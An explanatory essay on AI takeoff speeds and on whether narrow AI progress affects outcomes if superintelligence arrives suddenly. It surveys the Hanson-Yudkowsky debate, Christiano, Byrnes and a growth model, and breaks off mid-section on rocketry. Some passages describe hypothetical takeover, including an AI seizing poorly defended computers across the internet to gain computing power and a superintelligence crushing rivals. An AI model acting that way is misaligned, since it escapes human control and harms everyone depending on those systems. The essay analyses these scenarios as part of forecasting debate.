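# Whether near-term narrow AI progress matters if AI takes off suddenly

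## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence has mostly advanced one skill at a time. Programs beat the best human players at chess and then at Go. Later systems learned to predict the shapes of proteins, and others after them learned to write software. Many forecasters expect AI eventually to match people at almost all mental work. They disagree about how long AI would then take to far exceed human ability, and some expect it to take only weeks or months.

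Suppose an AI matched a skilled human researcher in March, and its successors far surpassed every human expert by the end of April. Would it matter how good AI had been at Go, protein folding or coding the year before? One answer is no, because a system that far ahead could redo in days whatever the earlier programs had done. The opposing answer is yes, because the earlier advances helped determine when the takeoff happened, which laboratory it happened in and what everyone else had ready.

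### From narrow AI to superintelligence

Narrow AI is AI that is good at one task or a limited set of tasks, such as playing Go or predicting protein structures. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work a skilled person can.

Forecasters use "AGI" loosely. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list eight definitions in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. OpenAI's charter requires only that a system do "most economically valuable work" at human level or better, while a stricter definition requires it to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation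 of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work. Both dates now look very late, but the 69-year gap came from one group answering two similar questions.

The definition of AGI also affects how long a takeoff seems to last. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a mild version of it in mind. A milder AGI would arrive earlier, so the time from AGI to far more powerful AI looks longer.

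Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. On most accounts, AI would reach that level by recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

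Good's argument concerns what happens after a machine far surpasses human intelligence. It doesn't depend on what less capable machines did before then, which is one reason people who accept the argument may doubt that progress in narrow AI matters.

But such a loop need not lead to an intelligence explosion. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies the term "recursive self-improvement" even when people still do almost all the work or the gains soon fizzle out. In that wide sense, recursive self-improvement has been happening for a decade. Ord's examples include AI that found better algorithms for training neural networks in 2016, AI that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022, and AI that now helps to write the code of new AI systems.

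### Two ways to measure a takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A sudden takeoff, which many writers call fast or hard, lasts days to months. In a gradual takeoff, weaker AI changes the world greatly before AGI arrives.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff by the clock in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His clock runs from a system of roughly human level to one that vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of the rival usages, gives his three classes:

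- A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days.
- A moderate takeoff takes months or years.
- A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, which Bostrom thought would give governments time to react.

The March and April case falls in the gap between the fast and moderate categories. Bostrom's measure also depends on two thresholds, "human-level" and "superintelligent", that nobody knows how to locate exactly.

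Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 to define takeoff speed by economic growth. By his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. It is fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. The four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise every takeoff would count as slow, because any year in which output doubles falls within a four-year period in which a growing economy at least doubles.

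Both slow and fast takeoffs would require extreme growth. At 3 per cent growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one requires 100 per cent. An economy whose successive doublings took 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years would count as a slow takeoff, although the last three would take only seven years in total. An economy that went straight from 3 per cent growth to doubling in a year would count as a fast takeoff. Output might also never double in a single year, which *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* calls "no takeoff".

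Little in history resembles Christiano's fast case. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for times when world output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Estimates of output that far back are rough, so this is weak evidence about precedents, but it suggests that the fast case would be a sharp break from past growth.

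The two measures cover different stretches of time, so a takeoff can be slow on one and sudden on the other. Suppose AI short of human level doubles the world economy in four years, and AGI then arrives and becomes superintelligent in six weeks. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, but the step from AGI to superintelligence is sudden in calendar time.

Several forecasters expect something close to that combination. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes Christiano as saying that people in AI safety roughly agree that progress would be very rapid once human-level AI existed, and disagree mainly about what happens before then. Tom Davidson's report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy focuses mostly on the earlier period, which begins when AI has a huge impact but still falls short of people and ends when it reaches human level. His summary, *What a compute centric framework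 says about AI takeoff*, defines that period as the time from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of economic tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's best guess is that the later step, from AGI to superintelligence, would take less than a year unless people chose to go slower.

So even if takeoff is sudden, weaker AI may have changed the world a lot or a little by the time it starts. The word "slow" obscures this. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* objects that scenarios called "slow" may arrive sooner than those called "fast", and recommends "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead. A gradual takeoff can come sooner because weaker AI speeds up the research that leads to AGI.

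### Speed, jumps and leads

People often picture sudden takeoff as one laboratory making one great leap. This combines three properties that can vary separately: how fast capability grows, whether it grows smoothly or in jumps, and whether one project ends up far ahead. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, calls these speed, continuity and polarity. A plainer word for polarity is "concentration".

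Growth can be extremely fast without a jump. Ray Solomonoff's toy model of 1985, which Ord retells, supposes that AI researchers do the work of making computers faster. Each time computing speed doubles, the researchers also run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the second takes one and the third takes six months. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

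and before the fourth year is out the model has passed every finite speed. A real process would run into physical limits well before that. But every step in the model follows from the same rule as the step before it, and nothing in the sequence is a leap.

Whether an onlooker would call AI progress a leap depends on the trend they expected. Katja Grace of AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the past rate would have produced the same gain. In Solomonoff's model, someone who expected a doubling every two years would be badly surprised in year four, unlike someone who had noticed that the intervals were halving. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* makes the same point with the industrial revolution, which a forecaster extrapolating from the eighteenth century would have missed.

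The self-improvement loop alone does not establish a jump. According to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, Good's kind of argument gives a sufficient condition for very rapid growth, since AI that outdoes people at everything relevant can improve itself quickly. An argument for a jump also needs the premise that self-improvement goes abruptly from impossible to possible. If AI slightly below human level can already do some of the work of improving AI, research accelerates before AI reaches human level.

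A jump can also happen without a loop, and *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes two ways. There might be so many idle chips when the right software appears that its makers can scale it up at once. Or a system, such as a nearly complete emulation of a human brain, might do very little until someone adds the last essential part.

Concentration is a separate matter. CeSIA expects a fast takeoff to favour a single leader, since rivals have less time to catch up. At the extreme, that leader would hold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all others. But *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* points out that progress could also accelerate everywhere at the same rate, leaving nobody in front. Whether one project pulls ahead depends largely on how easily projects can copy or trade each other's advances.

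The positions of four people in this debate show how the properties combine. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* classifies the positions of Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about sudden takeoff in 2008. The wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* adds the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

| | Intelligence explosion? | Jump around human level? | One project far ahead? |
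|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano | Yes | No | No |
| Kokotajlo | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hanson | No | No | No |

Hanson expected an economy that doubles every few weeks or months, though his row may suggest a forecast of calm. Kokotajlo's row combines smooth progress with a single dominant project. The labels simplify people's views somewhat. The wiki page notes that Kokotajlo has several scenarios in mind, and Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

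### What "narrow" has come to mean

The people who first argued about sudden takeoff used "narrow AI" to mean single-purpose programs. A stronger chess program, for example, was no better at anything else. Their scenarios centred on a seed AI, a hypothetical first system that starts recursive self-improvement and might be built by a small group. Chess programs and seed AI seemed to be different kinds of thing. Yudkowsky, who coined "seed AI" in 1998, still made this distinction in 2017, when he remarked that Go-playing ability had recently improved very fast without anything he would call seed AI. Eric Drexler, who pictured future AI as a collection of specialised services, expected separate systems to outperform any single system at each task before one system could do them all.

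The leading models of late 2026 do not fit the old division between narrow and general AI. A single model writes software, translates and answers questions about chemistry, so it is not narrow in the early sense, but it is much better at some of these tasks than at others. Researchers call such a profile "jagged". In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues measured this unevenness with tests of ten cognitive domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. According to Sarma and colleagues, the tests put GPT-4 at 27 per cent of the way to AGI and GPT-5 at 57 per cent, with critical weaknesses in areas such as long-term memory. Newer models have since overtaken both, but the results show that an overall score can double while a basic ability stays poor.

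"Narrow progress" can therefore mean either a better single-purpose system, such as a program that predicts protein structures, or a gain in one skill of a general-purpose model, such as coding. Whether it matters in a sudden takeoff may well depend on which is meant. A better protein predictor helps biologists but does little for AI research, unless its methods or commercial success benefit that research too. A general-purpose model that codes better is better at part of the work of building AI. When OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the company called it "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". Nobody could have said this of a program that plays Go, though it is a company's description of its own product and doesn't measure how much the model contributed.

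Uneven capabilities also make it hard to say when takeoff starts. If a model outdoes nearly every human programmer but still fails at things a new employee learns in a week, there is no particular day on which it becomes "human-level". Tobias Baumann anticipated this difficulty, arguing that AI would probably surpass people in some domains and not in others. He proposed tracking the share of economic activity that autonomous AI systems carry out.

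### Four effects to look for

Whether narrow progress "matters" depends on what it is supposed to change. We can make the question definite by comparing two histories that are identical at the outset, except that in one of them AI learned to predict protein structures, or to write good code, several years sooner. We then look for later differences in four places.

- The date of takeoff. Better narrow AI could bring the date forward by helping researchers or attracting money. It could also push the date back, for instance if an early accident led governments to restrict the work.
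- The leader. A company or country might owe its position at the start of takeoff to skills that its earlier systems had. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. Planned Obsolescence gives the extreme case, in which six months' lead in AI turns into a lead of centuries in weapons technology.
- People's preparedness. This includes laws, institutions, safety methods and the tools that people have to hand when takeoff begins. It also includes experience: Ord warns that larger jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful AI does.
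- The final outcome, meaning how the world goes in the long run, including whether people keep control of it.

Preparedness depends more on whether a capability is used than on whether it has been invented. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed, and when it affects society, and the delays between these vary enormously. Electric power took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. A program that finds flaws in software protects nobody until someone runs it and fixes the flaws. If takeoff starts a month after the program is built, the program may not have made anyone safer by then.

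A change in one thing, such as the date of takeoff, need not change another, such as the long-run result. Suppose faster progress in coding brings takeoff forward by two years. The long-run result could be the same as before if the same laboratory still leads, under the same laws and with equally good safety methods. It could be very different if safety researchers would have used those two years to solve a crucial problem.

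The irrelevance argument holds that a sudden takeoff would make narrow progress irrelevant to the final outcome. Someone who accepts it can still grant that better coding models shift the date of takeoff by years. Nobody can observe the long-run outcome in advance, and narrow progress seems able to alter it only by changing when takeoff happens, who leads it or how prepared people are. A case against the argument therefore needs evidence that narrow progress changes at least one of these, and a reason to think the difference would persist after takeoff.

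## The argument that a sudden takeoff makes narrow progress irrelevant

There are three arguments that narrow progress will not affect the long-run outcome. AGI might come from a line of research that does not build on narrow AI. The gains during takeoff might be so large that earlier progress makes no difference. Or takeoff might happen inside a single project before AI has changed much outside it. Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the other two.

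Most of the premises come from Yudkowsky and Steven Byrnes. Yudkowsky defended them against Hanson in blog posts in late 2008, which *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints with later additions. "Foom" was his word for an AI becoming far smarter than anything else around over weeks or hours. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, defends a similar view today. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he estimates that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI safety and governance disagree with him.

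Yudkowsky's and Byrnes's premises support the limited claim that the abilities of earlier AI systems make little difference. Both think that some of what people do before takeoff matters. Yudkowsky thought the outcome would depend on how carefully someone crafted the first superintelligence, and Byrnes wants researchers to work out how to control the dangerous kind of AI before it looks relevant to anyone else.

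### AGI from a separate line of research

One argument denies that narrow systems are steps towards AGI:

1. AGI requires an insight into intelligence that nobody has yet, and better narrow systems bring that insight no closer.
2. An AGI with the right design can learn any narrow skill for itself, so it needs nothing from the systems that had the skill before.
3. The long-run outcome depends on the AGI and on the people who build it.
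4. Narrow progress therefore leaves the long-run outcome unchanged.

People often illustrate this with aeroplanes and rockets, since better aeroplanes do not seem to lead to rockets.

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky held that intelligence depends mostly on "architecture", the way a mind is set up to learn, and far less on how much a system already knows. He thought good architecture comes from deep insights. He and Hanson disagreed about this when discussing Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat had earlier built Eurisko, a program that improved some of its own rules and then stalled. Lenat concluded that AI researchers overrated architecture, and that programs learned slowly because they knew so little. Hanson found this plausible and pointed out that, if true, it made a sudden takeoff driven by better architecture less likely.

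Yudkowsky thought that Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed testing a program by replacing every English word in it with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before, but most of Cyc's supposed knowledge would vanish. Hanson answered that the same treatment would destroy a person's ability to hold a conversation, so it was a poor test of the knowledge needed for conversation.

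Yudkowsky also doubted that narrow systems could approach general intelligence one job at a time. He thought a program might beat people at chess by specialised means, but would need a whole mind to do biology research as a human does, and that mind could learn many other jobs too. He compared a human-like specialist to an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs or dishwashers.

Hanson's main reply was that capability comes from accumulating many pieces. In a later post he imagined a genius who discovers a deep theory of cities, designs a perfect city and grows rich enough to conquer the world. Nobody fears this, he wrote, because a city works well by getting lots of details right, and no single theory supplies them all. He thought minds were like that too. Their parts depend on one another in too many ways for anyone to redesign the whole at once, so they improve gradually.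 If Hanson is right, some of the pieces that AGI needs may well come from narrow systems.

Byrnes believes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, lack it. His evidence is the human brain, whose design has to fit in a fairly small genome and changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans invented farming, computers and rockets without any further change to that design. Byrnes thinks that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is roughly one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units, and that nobody yet knows how the algorithm works.

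This view also gives a reason to believe premise 2. Suppose a company wants to use AI for industrial design. Economists expect people to adapt the AI to the job, and many AI researchers expect other AIs to do that eventually. Byrnes expects that nobody will need to, because an AGI would learn the job itself, just as a person can learn industrial design without a new kind of brain.

The brain shows that a compact design for general intelligence exists, but not how hard that design is to find or whether narrow AI could help find it. A comment on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that a 30-page guide could convey much of how language models work, yet it took many years of research to learn what the guide would contain. It also argues that an early, weak form of the new design would probably appear first, and that people would combine it with language models to get useful results sooner. Narrow progress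 would then contribute directly to the new line of research.

Byrnes doubts that language models will discover the missing design themselves. He expects them to remain ordinary research tools, like Google or the programming library PyTorch. He adds that he may not care whether they discover it, because he is concerned with what happens afterward. That answer may suit his purposes, but it doesn't support premise 1. If existing AI finds the new design ten years before people would have, narrow progress has brought takeoff forward by ten years.

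### Gains that dwarf the starting point

Someone may grant that narrow progress contributes to AGI and still think that takeoff makes the contribution negligible:

1. The more capable an AI is, the faster it can improve itself.
2. Once an AI is improving itself, its gains soon exceed all earlier progress many times over.
3. A difference that is tiny beside those gains makes no difference to the outcome.
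4. Narrow progress before takeoff therefore makes no difference to the outcome.

Hanson came close to stating this argument when he tried to summarise Yudkowsky's position. In his summary, a system that grows faster eventually wins, whatever its initial disadvantage, so a single computer might go within a few days from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world. Yudkowsky did not fully accept the summary. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he described a primitive AI becoming a sophisticated one as a major possibility, but only one of those on his list.

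The principle in Hanson's summary holds for two things that grow at different rates. Savings that earn 10 per cent a year, for example, will eventually overtake any sum that earns 5 per cent. But to find out whether narrow progress matters, we need to compare two projects that improve by the same rule and start from different points.

The model below draws on Yudkowsky's own mathematics. He contrasted a bond whose owner spends the interest, which pays the same amount each year, with one whose owner reinvests it, so that the amount already held determines how fast it grows. He expressed this as a change from y = f(t), where progress depends only on time, to dy/dt = f(y), where the rate of progress depends on the level already reached. He also warned that solving such equations would not describe a real self-improving AI, so the model is an illustration, not a forecast.

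Let I be an AI's capability at AI research, and suppose that

dI/dt = k I^(1+e).

Here k sets the overall pace, and e, an ordinary number rather than the constant 2.718…, sets how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. If e is zero, growth is exponential. If e is positive, the growth rate itself keeps rising. To find how long capability takes to go from its starting level, I₀, to infinity, we add up the time that each small gain takes:

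T = ∫ dI / (k I^(1+e)), from I₀ to infinity, = 1 / (e k I₀^e).

Take e = 1 and k = 0.1 a year, so that a project with a capability of 1.0 is improving at 10 per cent a year. It diverges, or passes every finite level, after 10 years. A project that starts at 1.1 diverges after 9.1 years. On the way, their capabilities are:

| Year | Project starting at 1.0 | Project starting at 1.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
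| 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 10 | 110 | 11 |

By year 9 a 10 per cent lead has become an elevenfold lead. The initial advantage of 0.1 is less than a thousandth of the leader's capability of 110, as premise 2 implies. But without that advantage the leader would be at 10. Premise 3 fails in this model because the head start makes a large difference to the final total despite being a tiny share of it.

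The faster-than-exponential growth that makes earlier progress look trivial also magnifies an early lead, so the head start matters more here than it would under slower growth. If both projects grew exponentially at the same rate, the leader would stay exactly 10 per cent ahead. If both gained a fixed 0.1 a year, they would stand at 1.9 and 2.0 in year 9, and the lead would have shrunk to about 5 per cent.

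The elevenfold figure depends on how we measure capability, and there is no agreed scale. Ord notes that chess ratings are essentially logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, so the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on the other. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between 10 and 110 would look much smaller. But the lead in time is about 11 months on any scale, because the slower project takes that long to get from 1.0 to 1.1 and then follows the leader's path exactly.

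If both projects have a common ceiling of 1,000, the leader reaches it after 9.1 years and the other project after 10.0, still about 11 months later. The argument is right that the starting point doesn't affect the final level, but it does affect which project gets there first and when. When the leader reaches 1,000, its rival has a capability of only about 11. A real leader might use those 11 months to make sure that its rival never caught up. The equation doesn't include such interference, nor does it include the rival copying the leader, which would shrink the gap.

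The idea that every takeoff would reach the same ceiling is an assumption. Ord lists several kinds of limit, and some depend on how the takeoff began. An AI could be limited by its basic design, the available training data or the chips it runs on, and stall far below what physics allows. Two takeoffs that started from different kinds of AI might therefore end at different levels. If narrow progress influenced which kind of AI came first, its effect could last after growth had stopped.

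Ord also argues that capability can reach infinity only if the time needed to design and train each better AI shrinks towards zero fast enough, which he thinks highly unlikely. Growth might instead speed up until the rounds of improvement could get no shorter, continue as a very fast exponential and then level off. In the example, suppose each project's growth rate stops rising at a capability of 10, when capability is doubling about every eight months. The leader would then settle at about 2.5 times its rival's capability until it neared a ceiling. That is much less than elevenfold, but still more than its original 10 per cent lead.

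Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to either fizzle out or explode, like a nuclear chain reaction, rather than grow smoothly. This leaves even more room for the starting point to matter. A chain reaction dies away if each neutron leads to 0.9994 more, but keeps growing until something stops it if each leads to 1.0006 more, a difference of about a tenth of one per cent. *Hard Takeoff* describes an AI that would have needed fifty years to make the improvements it had already identified, but that took over poorly defended computers across the internet and so gained enough computing power to explode. If there is a threshold of this kind, a small amount of earlier progress could determine whether a system crosses it this year or much later.

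Some readers of that essay questioned whether the divide was so sharp. One pointed out that in the simplest equation, dy/dt = my, the constant m can take any value, so there is no gap between slow and fast growth. Another asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a gentle takeoff while declining to predict the path a takeoff would follow. He replied that you can judge how small a target is without knowing exactly where an asteroid will go. That is fair, but ruling out a gentle takeoff this way requires some idea of how the possible paths are distributed, and his evidence for that came mostly from natural selection and human history.

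Narrow progress enters the growth model through the starting point. Write

I₀ = C + aN,

where N is the amount of narrow progress, a is how much each unit of it adds to capability at AI research, and C is capability from every other source. With C = 1 and N = 1, the project that started at 1.1 has a = 0.1. If a were 0.01, narrow progress would bring the divergence forward by only about five weeks. If a = 0, N drops out of the equation and affects neither the date nor the leader. The claim that AGI will come from a separate line of research amounts to saying that a = 0.

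The value of a depends on the kind of narrow progress, and is probably larger for a coding model than for a protein predictor. Even a = 0 would not quite make narrow progress irrelevant, because it could also change C or k. Success with one kind of AI might pay for research into another, or for chips that the other can use. Byrnes expects that when AGI arrives, the world will already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AGIs. Companies are buying many of those chips to train and run the models that he regards as a dead end.

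### One project in an unprepared world

The remaining argument depends less on the final level of capability than on who has time to respond:

1. Takeoff will begin inside one project, which can improve its AI without much help from outside.
2. Until then, AI will not have changed the world much.
3. Takeoff will end before rivals can copy the project or governments can intervene.
4. Narrow progress therefore has no opportunity to affect the outcome through companies, laws or defences.

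Yudkowsky supported premise 1 by arguing that improvements are hard to trade between AI systems. In 2008 the projects that aimed at general AI all used different architectures, and a programmer with a new system would usually train it from scratch rather than import what another had learned. An AI could change its own code far more easily than it could trade the change to an AI with a different design. AIs able to understand and adapt one another's improvements would already be able to do AI research, and he expected takeoff to have begun by then. Hanson, as Yudkowsky understood him, expected something more like an economy, in which many specialised AIs trade knowledge and grow together.

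Hanson tested premise 1 against the case of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build still better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Hanson argued that if a small group could ever improve its way to dominance, this one should have. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. He explained this by saying that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools never changed the brains of the people who used them, so the self-improvement loop was too weak. The example therefore counts against a small team of people becoming dominant through better tools, but less clearly against an AI doing so by rewriting its own methods of thinking.

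The argument depends a good deal on how long the takeoff lasts. Yudkowsky expected weeks or less, but he said that his argument would survive a takeoff of two years. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secret for two years would be difficult but not unprecedented. So even on his account, the argument survives a two-year takeoff only if outsiders fail to notice or to act. Whether they notice may depend on what they have learned to look for from earlier AI.

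Byrnes gives estimates for a similar scenario. He thinks that once the new kind of AI is clearly relevant to AGI, researchers will need between zero and 30 person-years of work to reach superintelligence, and he expects this to take between zero and two calendar years. He takes the scenario *AI 2027* to imply millions of person-years for the same step. He also guesses that someone could train a human-level system on hardware comparable to one gaming graphics card, so tens of thousands of groups might be able to do it. Developers would need so little money that they would have little reason to sell an early version. Byrnes therefore expects superintelligence to arrive before anyone has put the new kind of AI to much use, in a world not wildly different from today's. He doesn't think this requires recursive self-improvement, though self-improvement could shorten the last stretch.

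Christiano disputes premise 2. He believes that weaker AI will have radically transformed the world before anyone builds powerful AGI. Astral Codex Ten describes him as the heir to Hanson's side of the debate, reviving some of Hanson's arguments and adding new ones. His main argument is that developers try to make each system as useful as they can, trading off qualities such as generality and speed. As methods improve, the best available combination should get better fairly steadily. So before there is an AI that can transform the world in a year, there should be a slightly worse one that can transform it more slowly.

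Human evolution looks like the strongest precedent for a sudden leap. *Hard Takeoff* points out that humans share about 95 per cent of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains around four times as large, yet only humans build a technological civilisation. In what he called a light suggestion, Yudkowsky proposed that a mind might become vastly more powerful when evolution or a programmer adds the last part. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology. AI developers do select for usefulness, so they should find and exploit the intermediate stages that evolution passed over.

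Byrnes argues, in response to Christiano, that progress can be smooth only if something holds the new kind of AI back after it has become impressive, and takes a long time to remove. He can't think of anything that would. The long reply beneath his essay suggests that the system's need for computing power could. An early version might outdo people at some tasks but need 1,000 times as much computing power as the human brain to match a top expert. Researchers would then have to close that gap by improving the algorithm. Byrnes compares the new AI to AlphaZero, which taught itself Go and other games and needed little extra work to go from skilled to superhuman. The reply estimates that AlphaZero would need roughly 30 to 300 times more computing power for that step. Whether that is a lot depends on how much its developers already have.

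Byrnes also argues that a transformed world might not help. He thinks that even if AGIs of middling ability spread around the world for five years before superintelligence arrived, the superintelligence could still outbid or crush them all. It would have too many opportunities that only it could exploit, including computers that nobody had secured against an attacker of its ability. This argument depends again on the size of the later gains rather than on premise 2, and it has the same weakness. Even if the superintelligence could overpower everything else, those five years might have determined who built it, who controlled it and what safeguards it had.

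### What each argument must establish

Anyone whose argument relies on a separate line of research must show that *a* is close to zero for every important kind of narrow progress, including coding and mathematics. They must also show that the money, chips and researchers that narrow AI attracts do not bring the decisive insight closer. Showing that a simple core exists would not establish either point. It would help to explain in detail how someone could find the core without using AI systems that already do part of the research.

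Anyone who argues from the size of the later gains has to show that neither the date of takeoff nor which project is ahead affects the long-run outcome. Showing that all projects face the same ceiling is not enough if the first to reach it could shut out the others. They would also have to explain why another 11 months of safety research could not change what the leading AI tries to do. Yudkowsky and Byrnes both think the outcome depends on how well people have learned to shape an AI's goals, so neither can easily treat the date as unimportant.

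Defenders of the single-project argument must show that AI will remain too weak to change companies, laws or security until the project is close to takeoff, and that the takeoff will then be too short for anyone outside to respond. They also need a reason to think that the project did not benefit from earlier AI. A laboratory that nobody else can catch may have gained its lead by using a coding model it built the year before.

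## What the comparison of aeroplanes and rockets shows

People who expect AGI to come from a separate line of research often compare narrow AI to aeroplanes and AGI to a Moon rocket. Aeroplanes improved enormously during the twentieth century, but no aeroplane, however good, could have flown to the Moon. The roboticist Rodney Brooks sets out the comparison in detail in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, an essay from about 2020, but his conclusion does not support the argument that narrow AI progress is irrelevant.

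### Brooks's aeroplanes and Dreyfus's tree

Brooks compares AI research from 1956 onwards to early flight in balloons, tethered kites and gliders. He says that around 2010 deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, did for AI what a light and powerful engine did for flight. He compares reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. He thinks another century of improving today's basic design would not get us there, and that we would have to invent the equivalent of rockets, which "use a different set of principles, equations, and methodologies".

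Brooks uses the comparison to defend long timelines. He writes that in surveys he usually expects human-level AI to take ten or twenty times as long as the next most pessimistic expert does. He doesn't predict that someone will suddenly build the rocket, and he thinks the aeroplanes matter. Flight affected war within two decades, carried the letters of credit that global commerce relied on, and brought crowds of tourists to Inca citadels. He expects current AI to have effects on that scale over many decades, while researchers replace deep learning with something better, as engineers replaced the engines of 1903.

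On Brooks's account, narrow AI matters a great deal, because whoever eventually builds AGI will do so in a world that narrow AI has already changed. His comparison supports the irrelevance argument only if we also assume that AGI will come soon and then outstrip everything else within weeks or months. The history of rocketry does not support that assumption. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the basic equation of rocket flight in 1903, Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926, and people landed on the Moon in 1969.

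Brooks also argues that we don't know how deep our "gravity well" is, meaning how hard human-level AI will turn out to be. Tsiolkovsky's equation shows how much that could matter:

launch mass ÷ mass that reaches orbit = e^(v/u),

where e is the constant 2.718…, v is the speed needed for orbit and u is the speed of the exhaust. A low orbit around the Earth needs about 7.9 kilometres a second, and the exhaust of a good chemical rocket leaves at about 4.4. The ratio is then about 6, if we ignore air resistance and the cost of climbing against gravity. For planets of the same density, v is proportional to the diameter. Doubling the Earth's diameter would therefore square the ratio, to 36. Brooks also imagines a planet 32,000 miles across, four times the Earth's diameter, where the ratio would be about 1,300.

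The analogy illustrates uncertainty well, but it doesn't support a long delay in particular. If nobody knows how deep the well is, it could be shallow. Brooks writes both that human-level AI will be out of reach for a very long time and that we do not know for how long. The first claim needs its own evidence. He acknowledges that he held the belief before he found the analogy.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a similar comparison half a century earlier, in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). Two AI researchers, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the Moon. His example was a program that answered questions about baseball in a tiny vocabulary. People had described it as an important first step towards explaining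 comprehension.

Dreyfus asked whether AI was more like a body approaching the speed of light, for which each gain in speed is harder than the last, or like a man trying to reach the Moon by climbing a tree. Progress slows or stops in both cases, so neither analogy describes a sudden takeoff.

His own forecasts have fared badly. He thought that major advances in two of his four types of intelligent activity would require an entirely different kind of computer. He also used chess programs as an example of stagnation, but in 1997 a digital computer beat the world champion, largely by searching enormous numbers of positions. He was more accurate about the other methods of his day. Translation and image recognition improved most after researchers switched from hand-written rules to neural networks that learn from examples.

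In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus granted that even the rule-based work had produced ideas about organising data that helped other, more flourishing parts of computer science. He also thought that limited AI could be useful for jobs such as exploring planets. A man in a tree produces nothing that a rocket engineer can use, so the tree comparison understates what the early researchers achieved, even by Dreyfus's own account.

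### What rocketry took from aviation

Brooks concedes that the technologies of aeroplanes and rockets are "not completely disjoint". The irrelevance argument works only if the overlap was negligible, which we can check against the historical record.

Rocketry could not take its engines or its theory of flight paths from aviation. Ordinary aircraft engines need oxygen from the air to burn fuel, and wings need air to produce lift. A rocket carries its own oxygen or another chemical that does the same job, so it can work in a vacuum. Orbital mechanics, which describes how bodies move under gravity, came from Kepler and Newton in the seventeenth century.

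Height was also the wrong thing to measure, because staying in orbit requires sideways speed. The speed needed is around 30 times that of an airliner, which means around 1,000 times the energy of motion per kilogram. In 1963 the X-15, an experimental aeroplane with a rocket engine, climbed to 108 kilometres, above the usual boundary of space, but came straight back down. Its highest speed on any flight was about a quarter of what an orbit requires.

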